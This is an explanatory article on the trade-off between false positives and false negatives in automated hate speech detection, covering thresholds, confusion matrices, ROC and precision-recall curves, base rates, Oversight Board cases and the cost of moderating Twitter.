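# False positives and false negatives in automated hate speech detection, and how to choose an acceptable balance

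## What are the two errors, and why does reducing one increase the other?

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. Laws and platform rules define hate speech differently, but the main program, called a classifier, always labels each post as either hateful or not hateful. A false positive, or Type I error, is a post that the classifier flags as hateful when it is not. A false negative, or Type II error, is a hateful post that the classifier does not flag. Anyone who runs such a system has to accept some of both errors, and the simplest way to reduce one is to allow more of the other.

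The Oversight Board has thoroughly documented a case of each error on Facebook. The Board hears appeals against the content decisions of Meta, Facebook's owner, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells, about the unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The artist titled it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a slogan of the forced assimilation behind such schools, and wrote that its sole purpose was to bring awareness to the story. According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, no user reported the post, but two of Meta's classifiers together flagged it for human review. One analysed the content and found, with low confidence, that it broke the rules; the other used contextual signals to predict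 that many people might see it. A reviewer removed the post as hate speech, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case, and the Board found it "unambiguously not hate speech".

The false negative is a Facebook post from April 2023. A user in Poland, whose profile included the words "I am a transphobe", posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves and the phrase "spring cleaning". In its decision *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, the Oversight Board read this as a call for transgender people to die by suicide. Eleven users reported the post twelve times. Meta's automated systems closed ten of the reports, including all those for hate speech. They closed the first hate speech report because the post had low severity and virality scores, and later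 ones as duplicates. Human reviewers saw two reports made under the suicide and self-injury policy and one of three appeals, and found no violation each time. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

Software and people both contributed to each mistake, so these are errors of a moderation system more than of a classifier alone. Expected reach also affected which post was reviewed. The wampum belt post went to a reviewer on a doubtful score because many people might see it, while the Polish post, with under 50 reactions, ranked too low for anyone to review its hate speech reports. A platform can reduce misses like the Polish post by acting on more doubtful posts, but it will then also act wrongly on more posts like the wampum belt one.

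### From text to score to action

Most classifiers compute a score before they label a post "hateful" or "not hateful". The score is usually a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely the post is to be hateful. *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM* (Widiyastuti, Ariyanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that does this for Indonesian tweets. A program puts the tweet in lower case, removes links and user names, and replaces slang with standard forms. It then turns each word into a list of 100 numbers. One layer of the network detects patterns in three-word sequences, the next combines them with the context to the left and right, and a final step converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

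The network learns from tweets that people have labelled. Those labels are the ground truth, the answers used to judge whether a classifier's output is right or wrong. In training, a hateful tweet with score *s* receives a penalty of −log *s*, and a non-hateful one receives −log(1 − *s*). The penalty for a hateful tweet is therefore 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

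Acting on a score requires a threshold, the score above which the system treats a post as hateful. A team uses a threshold even if it never discusses one. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of models for hate speech moderation, points out that picking whichever of two labels scores higher amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

Real systems often have several thresholds. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) notes that platforms have to choose between allowing a post, flagging it automatically, removing it and routing it to a human reviewer. Stanford's *Precision and Recall Exercise*, a classroom task set in Nigeria, has students choose one threshold for removing posts and another for making the "report" button more prominent. Platforms also use scores to decide which posts human reviewers see first. A false positive may delete somebody's post or only take up a reviewer's time, depending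 on which action the threshold triggers.

### A thousand posts

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The prevalence, meaning the share of hateful posts among all posts, is then 10%. (Some platforms count views instead of posts.) Hate speech is much rarer than that on real platforms, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to check. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 125 posts, 80 of them hateful and 45 not. A confusion matrix sets such counts out against the ground truth:

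| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 (correct flags) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Not hateful | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correct passes) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The rates that researchers and platforms quote all come from this table. They differ in what they divide by.

- The false positive rate is the share of all non-hateful posts that the classifier flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
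- The false negative rate is the share of all hateful posts that it misses: 20 / 100 = 20%.
- Recall is the share of all hateful posts that it flags, or one minus the false negative rate: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 80 / 125 = 64%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that are flagged, which is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the system wrongly flags 45 of 900 harmless posts, so the false positive rate is 5%. But it flags only 125 posts in total, so 36% of its flags are wrong.

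Now let the platform keep the same classifier and the same posts and change only the threshold.

| | Flag everything | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 100 | 92 | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| False positives | 900 | 135 | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 8 | 20 | 45 | 100 |
| Correct passes | 0 | 765 | 855 | 891 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 100% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
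| False negative rate | 0% | 8% | 20% | 45% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 92% | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Precision | 10% | 41% | 64% | 86% | undefined |

As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.8, precision rises from 41% to 64% to 86%, and recall falls from 92% to 80% to 55%. The outer columns show that a platform can easily eliminate one error without a classifier, either by flagging every post, so that it misses no hate speech, or by flagging none, so that it never accuses anyone wrongly.

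The numbers alone don't determine which column is best. Among the three real thresholds, accuracy (the share of all posts classified correctly) is highest at 0.8, where it is 94.6%, even though the classifier there misses nearly half of the hateful posts. F1, a common summary measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.71, compared with 0.56 at 0.3 and 0.67 at 0.8. Anyone who picks a threshold by either measure is taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag.

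In a real test on 2,626 Indonesian tweets, Widiyastuti and colleagues' network correctly flagged 919 hateful tweets, missed 192, wrongly flagged 233 and correctly passed 1,282. Its recall was 83%, its false positive rate 15% and its precision 80%. The invented classifier at a threshold of 0.3 has the same false positive rate and higher recall but half the precision, because 42% of the Indonesian tweets were hateful, compared with 10% of the invented posts.

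### Why the errors move in opposite directions

Lowering a threshold adds posts to the flagged pile and never takes any out. False positives therefore cannot fall and false negatives cannot rise. That much is arithmetic and holds for any classifier. How steep the exchange is depends on which posts lie between the old threshold and the new one, and sorting the thousand posts by score makes this visible:

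| Score | Hateful | Not hateful | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 55 | 9 | 86% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 25 | 36 | 41% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 12 | 90 | 12% |
| 0.3 or below | 8 | 765 | 1% |

As the threshold falls, each extra hateful post caught brings more wrong flags. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 25 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 36 more harmless ones, or about 1.4 wrong flags per extra catch. Between 0.5 and 0.3, the ratio rises to 7.5. To catch every hateful post, the platform would have to flag 765 harmless ones just to get the last eight, or about 96 for each.

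The table also shows that this classifier is poorly calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 are hateful, as are about 40% of those that score 0.4. Here only 12% of the posts between 0.3 and 0.5 are hateful, so scores in that range overstate the chance that a post is hateful. The error counts don't require calibration, though. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, point out that a score need not be a probability, as long as a higher score means a higher chance of belonging to the class. Calibration matters to anyone who reads a score of 0.4 as "40% likely", and a platform that sets its threshold for this classifier on that reading will get many more wrong flags than it expects.

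Harmless posts get high scores largely because they resemble hateful ones. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compared the characteristic words of Reddit communities devoted to hostility towards a group with those of communities where members of that group support one another. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both lists together), was 0.28 for the communities about Black people, 0.50 for women and 0.76 for plus-size people. A filter that looks for such words will flag posts by the targets of hate speech as well as hateful posts.

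### The two curves

Three thresholds give three pairs of error rates. Trying every possible threshold gives a curve, and two versions of it are in common use.

The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The example classifier's curve passes through the points (1%, 55%), (5%, 80%) and (15%, 92%). Every ROC curve starts at the lower left corner, where the system flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where it flags everything. A classifier that scored posts at random would follow the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect one would pass through the upper left corner. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Joining the example's points with straight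 lines gives an area of about 0.93. This area measures how well the classifier ranks posts, and it is the same whether the platform sets its threshold at 0.3 or 0.8.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold, using posts with known labels and scores, as lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe. In the example, precision is 41% at 92% recall, 64% at 80% recall, and 86% at 55% recall. Lowering the threshold reduces precision only if the newly flagged posts contain a smaller share of hateful posts than those already flagged. They usually do, but sometimes they contain a larger share and precision rises, so this curve, unlike the ROC curve, can change direction.

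For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They then drew precision-recall curves for the best-scoring model they could find in each of eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. The main problem was offensive posts, which were aggressive or profane but didn't attack a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The models were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them, and about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such models suit triage, with people making the decisions.

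### The default hypothesis and the Neyman-Pearson lemma

The names Type I and Type II come from statistical testing. A test starts from a default, the null hypothesis, and either rejects it or keeps it. A Type I error rejects a default that is true, and a Type II error keeps one that is false. If the default is "this post is not hateful", a Type I error is a false positive. If the default were "this post is hateful", the names would swap, and a Type I error would be a false negative, which lets a hateful post through. Tong and colleagues reserve the name Type I for whichever error the user most wants to control, which in their cancer example is telling a sick patient that they are healthy.

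Taking "not hateful" as the default means presuming that a post is acceptable until there is evidence against it, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. This is a decision about how to treat speakers, which data cannot settle. Platforms do not always choose this default. When the Oversight Board examined the wampum belt case, Meta was internally instructing moderators to lean towards removal if a post contained hate speech and the user's intent was unclear, so the default had in effect become "hateful" for anyone quoting a slogan to condemn it.

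The default matters because the standard theory treats the two errors unequally. It limits the rate of Type I errors, then makes Type II errors as rare as that limit allows. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, observed that limiting Type I errors is easy, since a test can make them as rare as desired by rejecting the default less often. It is harder to find, among all tests with the same Type I error rate, the one with the lowest Type II error rate. Their solution is now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

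In words, and for posts: decide what share of harmless posts the platform will tolerate flagging. Then flag first the posts whose features are most typical of hateful posts relative to harmless ones, and work down the list until that allowance runs out. In symbols, let *x* stand for the features of a post and compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p(x | hateful) / p(x | not hateful).

The detector flags a post if Λ(x) is at least *c*, the value at which the false positive rate equals the allowance α. No other rule that uses the same features and keeps the false positive rate at or below α has a higher recall.

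The proof compares the lemma's rule with any other rule that flags the same share of harmless posts. Excluding the posts that both rules flag, each rule still flags an equal share of the harmless posts. But every post flagged only by the lemma's rule has a ratio of at least *c*, while every post flagged only by the other rule has a ratio below *c*. The posts flagged only by the lemma's rule must therefore include at least as large a share of the hateful posts.

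Of the hateful posts among the thousand, 55% score above 0.8, compared with 1% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 55. In the lower bands, the ratio falls to 6.25, then 1.2, then 0.09. If 5% of the harmless posts, or 45, may be wrongly flagged, the lemma's rule flags the top two bands and catches 80 hateful posts. Flagging a random half of the posts between 0.3 and 0.5 would also flag 45 harmless posts, but would catch only about six hateful ones.

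The lemma also justifies using a score and a single threshold. For a given prevalence, the probability that a post is hateful rises with its likelihood ratio, so a score that ranked posts by their true probability would also rank them by likelihood ratio, as the lemma requires. Nobody knows the true distributions of hateful and harmless language, so a trained classifier only approximates that ranking. The lemma describes the best curve that a given set of features allows, and real classifiers lie on or below it.

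A threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit on a sample can still exceed that limit in practice. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each and chose the lowest threshold that kept the Type I error (false positive) rate in each one within 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of them. They propose holding back examples of the default class (here, harmless posts) from training and using them to pick a stricter threshold, so that the chance of the true rate exceeding 5% stays under a second limit, also 5% by default. With 900 held-back posts, their formula permits roughly 34 wrong flags in the sample, while the simple method permits 45. With fewer than 59 held-back posts, their method cannot give the guarantee.

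The lemma does not determine how large α should be. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and remarked that the answer depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. In their view, mathematics could be used to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator had to choose the balance between them. In moderation, that balance is the error tolerance, the false positive and false negative rates a decision-maker is prepared to accept.

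Two features of their framework call for some caution when applied to speech. They offered a test as a "rule of behaviour" that keeps mistakes rare in the long run, not as a way to judge whether any particular decision is right. A false positive rate of 1% likewise doesn't help the artist whose post is wrongly flagged. They also held that when errors are unavoidable, only their frequency matters, not which samples they fall on. On that view, wrongly removing an insult between friends is as bad as wrongly removing a memorial, which a platform could reasonably dispute.

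### A new threshold or a better classifier

Changing the threshold moves the system along its existing ROC curve, so recall and the false positive rate rise or fall together. A better classifier moves the curve itself towards the upper left. If recall has risen and the false positive rate has fallen, changing the old classifier's threshold could not have produced the improvement.

In the Indonesian study, the neural network had lower rates of both errors than a random forest, an older kind of model that averages many decision trees. The random forest Widiyastuti and colleagues tested used word frequencies and a count of abusive words. It reached a precision of 75.8% and a recall of 78.3%, against 79.8% and 82.7% for the network. The comparison is a little rough because the random forest's reported accuracy fits its precision and recall only if about 49% of its test tweets were hateful, compared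 with 42% for the network. Whichever share is assumed for the random forest, it missed more hateful tweets and wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones.

*To Jev or Not?* examines decomposition, which replaces the single question of whether a text is hateful with several narrower ones. Decomposition also changes how readily a model answers "hate", so a better result could come merely from moving along the same trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives. As a control, the study tunes the threshold of the one-question classifier, trying every distinct score in the data, 0.5, and a value just below the lowest score, at which every text counts as hate. If the tuned classifier does as well as decomposition, the extra questions provide no benefit beyond that of a new threshold.

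Without a control of this kind, a badly placed threshold can be mistaken for a bad model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Laya reached 72.3% precision but only 6.1% recall on HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts. For every 100 posts it should have flagged, it correctly flagged about six and wrongly flagged about two others. These figures show that the model was operating at an extremely cautious point, but not what recall it could have reached at a lower threshold.

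Some classifiers are more sensitive to the choice of threshold than others. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) plotted F1 against the threshold for various hate speech detectors. Some had a broad plateau where the exact threshold hardly mattered, while others dropped sharply outside a narrow range. Perspective, a widely used scoring service due to shut down on December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), had a bell-shaped curve with an excellent peak and a fairly steep decline on either side. *Hatebench* attributes this to scores in the middle of the range. When many posts score close to the threshold, a small adjustment moves many of them across it. The threshold that gave the best F1 also differed substantially between detectors, so comparing them all at 0.5 partly measures how well 0.5 suits each one.

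## Why do classifiers that score well on test sets fail on real traffic?

Widiyastuti and colleagues' network reached 80% precision on a test set in which 42% of tweets were hateful. Hate speech is far rarer in ordinary Twitter traffic. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, on the day they studied, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages, and 0.12% of Indonesian tweets were. If the network made errors at the same rates on those Indonesian tweets as on its test set, its precision would drop to under 1%. Test sets also tend to leave out the harmless posts that are hardest to classify, which can make the error rates look lower than they would be on real traffic.

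### How rarity lowers precision

Bayes' theorem gives a classifier's precision from three numbers: the prevalence π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Of all posts, a share πR is both hateful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Dividing the hateful flags by all flags gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In a million posts at 0.29% prevalence, 2,900 are hateful and 997,100 are not. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 2,610 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 19,942 harmless ones. Its precision is 2,610 / 22,552, or about 12%. A platform that deleted everything this classifier flagged would delete nearly eight harmless posts for every hateful one.

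Rearranging the formula shows where the trouble comes from:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F.

The left side is the number of correct flags per wrong flag. On the right, π / (1 − π) is the number of hateful posts per harmless post, here 1/344, and R / F is the likelihood ratio of a flag, here 90% / 2% = 45. Multiplying the two gives about 0.13 correct flags per wrong one. For 90% precision, the platform needs nine correct flags per wrong one, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 3,100. At 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.03%, or one wrongly flagged post in about 3,400 harmless ones.

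Better recall hardly improves precision. If the classifier caught every hateful post but still wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, its precision would rise only to about 13%. When hate speech is this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

| Prevalence | Precision at 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate | False positive rate needed for 90% precision at 90% recall |
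|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 10% |
| 10% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 31% | 0.10% |
| 0.29% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 0.11% | 5% | 0.01% |

Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, because each is computed within one class, as *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) points out for filters that detect spam text messages. The filter in that study stayed fairly precise as spam became rarer because its false positive rate was only 0.82%. For hate speech at 0.29% prevalence and 90% recall, the same false positive rate would give a precision of only 24%.

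The ROC curve plots those same two rates, so it also looks the same at any prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing this in 2015, and traces the underlying mistake to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging evidence without considering how common the thing is. The invented classifier with an area of 0.93 under its ROC curve had 86% precision at a threshold of 0.8 when 10% of posts were hateful. If only 0.29% were hateful, its precision at that threshold would be 14%.

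### What test sets contain

Researchers use test sets rich in hate speech because random sampling finds so little of it. At 0.29% prevalence, an annotator would read about 345 random posts to find one hateful one, so collecting a thousand hateful examples would take about 345,000 labels. Most teams instead sample where they expect to find hate speech.

*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) uses collections with a much higher share of hate speech than Twitter. One contains 34,183 tweets from prominent extremist groups in the United States, 24% of them labelled as implicit hate speech. Another draws on Reddit and on Gab, a far-right social network, and 36% of it is hateful. A third consists of sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 11% of them contain explicit hate speech. Even this, the lowest of the three shares, is nearly 40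 times the share on Twitter.

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) reported a system with "over 80% accuracy". The researchers collected 49,311 tweets from 367 accounts that they identified by hand as jihadist. For comparison, they used 35,166 tweets from 66 accounts that discussed Islam, Iraq or Syria without spreading hate, and added 15,000 random tweets to make the two halves about equal. If 80% accuracy meant 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, precision at 0.29% prevalence would be about 1%. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.7% accurate on the same traffic. The classifier may also have learned the habits of those particular accounts, which would help it much more on the test set than on a platform.

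It also matters which non-hateful posts a test set includes. *PersonaHate* (2026) evaluates models on four widely used test sets and, where a set has more than two labels, removes the posts that annotators marked as merely offensive. This simplifies the test to two classes, but a platform can't remove its offensive posts before classifying the rest. If 2% of posts are offensive but not hateful, and a classifier flags one in five of them, those posts alone produce 4,000 wrong flags per million posts, compared with 2,900 posts that are actually hateful. None of those errors would appear in results from a test set without offensive posts.

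The way posts are selected can also make a test set harder than real traffic. Harmless posts from an extremist forum probably resemble hate speech more than the average post does, so a classifier's false positive rate may be lower on a platform than in the test. Its precision may still be low, as an experiment with chess videos shows.

In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić speculated that the cause was talk of "black against white". *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether classifiers could make such a mistake, using 681,995 comments from five chess channels. A classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the comments, and one trained on Stormfront posts flagged 0.43%. Their false positive rates therefore could not have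 been much higher than those figures, which would look excellent on most test sets. But when people read 1,000 of the flagged comments, they judged 82.4% harmless and 11.9% hateful, and could not decide on the rest. One harmless comment described White "stomping all over Black's defenses".

### One day of Twitter

A fair test of precision needs a random sample of traffic large enough to contain some hate speech, and such samples are rare because producing them takes so much work. Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period, collected about ten minutes after posting. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted towards tweets with more likes, replies and shares. They did the same for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

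To build the HateDay dataset, three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time, and the majority decided. Their agreement was only moderate, and the lead author checked every tweet that any of them marked as hateful. HateDay allows the comparison that enriched test sets can't provide.

The team then ran popular public classifiers on the random samples without adapting them. They scored each by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet in the classifier's ranked list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful tweets, here around 0.003.

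| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |

Perspective was the best classifier in all eight languages. Turkish had more hateful tweets than Spanish but a far lower score, so prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. English scored lower than French, Spanish, Portuguese and German, even though developers generally have more English data. The scores for Indonesian and Portuguese each rest on fewer than 40 hateful tweets, so they could easily have been different on another day.

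The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a large language model, with no examples and no training for the task. The prompt defined hate speech and told the model to answer "non-hate" if a post was merely offensive, political or profane. GPT-5.1 still had high recall but very low precision, and because it gave a label without a score, there was no threshold to adjust. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published results for one on these tweets, so it is unclear how much better they would do. Bayes' theorem doesn't rule out a model that wrongly flags only one harmless post in 3,400, but at that rate errors in the human labels would start to distort the measurement.

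The wrongly flagged tweets with the highest scores included offensive posts and many tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Others would have been hateful only in a particular context or with a small change in spelling.

A keyword search in the same study shows how hard this is. The team searched the full day's tweets for nine phrases in English, French, German and Spanish that call for killing or exterminating a protected group. They chose these phrases as the most unambiguous hate speech they could think of, but when they read the 90 matches, they judged only five to be real violent hate speech. A filter that deleted every match would have wrongly deleted 17 tweets for each correct deletion.

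### Sorting posts for human reviewers

A classifier too imprecise to delete posts can still save reviewers time, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets at average prevalence, that slice would hold 32,000 tweets, roughly 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting the whole slice would have a precision of under 5%. But a reviewer who read 32,000 randomly chosen tweets would find only about 93 hateful ones, so reading the highest-scoring tweets instead would turn up about 16 times as many.

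When human reviewers make the decision and judge correctly, a wrong flag only takes up reading time. At 100 tweets an hour, they would need 320 hours to read the top slice once, or about 13 minutes for each hateful tweet found. The other half of the hateful tweets are still false negatives, scattered through the remaining 968,000 tweets, where finding them takes far more work.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system to see how many moderators it would need. In their main version, moderators read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three of them judge each tweet, so each moderator position clears about 267 tweets a day. The system ranks tweets by the hate score multiplied by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The simulation counts every hateful tweet that reaches the moderators as removed before anyone else sees it.

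The simulation used the moderator numbers that Twitter, by then renamed X, reported in October 2023, on the assumption that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. Moderators would then prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which moderator numbers were available. Engagement would fall appreciably in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

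Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. Having moderators review 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue. Reducing engagement is cheaper because most hateful tweets attract little of it. Two-thirds got no response in the first ten minutes, and the 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of the total.

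These costs depend heavily on the assumptions. Preventing 80% of engagement costs 2.6% of revenue with one reviewer per tweet instead of three, and 1.3% if that reviewer also reads twice as fast. The main estimate was 2.9% in an earlier version of the study. The study assumes reviewers earn $20 an hour in the United States, and adjusts this down to $4.53 for Arabic based on prices in Egypt. The total covers only these wages, not managers, training or software.

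The study describes its review assumptions as conservative, and having three people read every tweet is expensive. Other assumptions make moderation look more effective than it would be. The simulation doesn't account for moderators' mistakes, such as those made by the reviewers of the wampum belt and the Polish post. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to decide which tweets moderators see and to measure how much engagement they prevent. Moderators can't prevent that engagement, because it has already happened by the time a platform can measure it. The figure can only stand in for later engagement, so the estimate is too optimistic if early engagement predicts later engagement poorly.

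### Is the problem money or technology?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate speech stays online because of both technical limits and how platforms choose to spend on moderation. As part of their evidence, they checked in February 2023 whether the 706 hateful tweets in their random language samples were still online, five months after posting. By then, 20.4% were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the tweets. The other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4%.

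Twitter suspended users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample about as often as other users (8.4% versus 8.2%). After adjusting for features of the tweet and its author, hateful tweets were 0.2 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear, and adult content 17 points. In the four country samples, hateful tweets were 5.5 points more likely to disappear in a simpler model, but mostly because of India.

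Tweets that all three annotators called hateful disappeared about as often (20.4%) as those that only one annotator called hateful (21.3%). If Twitter had been leaving hate speech up because it was hard to recognise, the clear cases should have disappeared more often than the doubtful ones. This seems to be the best evidence in the audit for the study's conclusion. The finding that violent hate speech was no more or less likely to disappear than other hate speech is weaker, because it is based on 60 violent tweets, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 15 percentage points.

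The comparison with scams also doesn't clearly show what Twitter prioritized, because scams may have been easier to detect. Twitter acted against scams almost entirely by suspending accounts, and scam accounts are often new, automated and repetitive, which software can detect without understanding the posts. Adjusting for signs of automation reduced the gap between scams and neutral tweets by only about a quarter, so easy detection probably isn't the whole explanation, but the audit can't fully separate its effect from that of Twitter's priorities.

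Two other sources look at posts that someone had already reported, so the platform didn't have to find them. In *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets, which made Twitter more likely to remove them, as one would expect if it was short of reviewers or wasn't looking. After Twitter changed owners in late 2022, even reports often had little effect. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *X Content Moderation Failure*, researchers reported 300 posts in August 2023 that they judged to be clear violations, and 259 (86%) were still up a week later. The Center is a campaign group and picked the posts itself, so this figure isn't an estimate for all hate speech on X. Still, a poor classifier can't explain why a reported post stays up if a person reviews it.

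The audit could not capture tweets that Twitter removed within the first ten minutes. If Twitter blocked some hate speech as soon as users posted it, the tweets left in the data would be the harder cases. The five violent tweets from the keyword search show that any such filter missed some explicit hate speech, but they don't show how much it blocked. The study also did not test Twitter's own classifiers, which could use an account's history and other signals that public models lack.

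The data cover only text from a single day, so they don't show how well classifiers handle images and video, or how the figures change during a war or an election. The platform has also changed. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* reports that X dropped its restrictions on misgendering and deadnaming transgender people in April 2023 but left its core definition of hate speech essentially unchanged. The base-rate problem would persist as long as hate speech remains rare, but the removal rates and staffing figures describe a company that has since changed how it operates.

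On balance, the conclusion holds up well for English, French and German. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech would cost an estimated 1.3% of revenue in English and about $21 million a year in German, both far below the largest fines regulators could impose. The conclusion is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, which account for much of the total cost because the classifiers rank tweets poorly in those languages. Platforms must then pay people to read many more harmless tweets for each hateful one they find, so a better classifier would achieve some of what a larger budget would.

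## Why can no classifier avoid both errors completely?

A classifier can avoid both errors on new posts only if its input always determines the correct label. If two posts with identical input deserve different labels, a classifier that gives them the same label gets one wrong. Hate speech produces many such pairs, because the same words can be an attack from one person and a quotation or a joke between friends from another. People who know the same facts also disagree about which label some posts deserve. On a fixed test set, a classifier can avoid every error by storing each post with its label and looking up the answers.

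### The lowest error rate any rule can reach

Suppose 100 posts are identical in everything the classifier receives as input, and 60 of them are hateful. Flagging all 100 produces 40 false positives, and passing all 100 produces 60 false negatives. Flagging only some doesn't help, because nothing in the input shows which ones to pick. A rule that flags a random share *q* of the posts makes, on average, 40*q* false positives and 60(1 − *q*) false negatives, for a total of 60 − 20*q* errors, which is never less than 40.

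Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve the Bayes error. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, given the classifier's input. The rule with the fewest errors flags the post if *p* is above 0.5, and is then wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give the average over all posts as

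Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)].

In the example, *p* is 0.6 for every post, so the Bayes error is 0.4. The Bayes error is zero only if *p* is 0 or 1 for practically every post.

The Bayes error depends on the information the classifier uses as well as on the posts. Suppose a rule classifies the thousand invented posts from the first section using only their four score bands. The smaller class in each band contains 9, 25, 12 and 8 posts, so the rule makes at least 54 errors. A rule that used the full text might separate some of the harmless posts from the hateful ones within a band, which would lower the minimum.

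A low Bayes error can be misleading when hate speech is rare. A rule that flags nothing is wrong only on the hateful posts, so at a prevalence of 0.29% the Bayes error can't exceed 0.29%. If every hateful post had the same input as a larger number of harmless ones, the rule with the fewest errors would flag nothing and miss all the hate speech. Like accuracy, the Bayes error counts a miss and a wrong flag as equally bad. A platform that considers misses worse will flag posts with *p* well below 0.5 and make more errors in total. It still can't avoid both errors, because whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, flagging a post risks a false positive and not flagging it risks a false negative.

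### How the same words can be hateful or harmless

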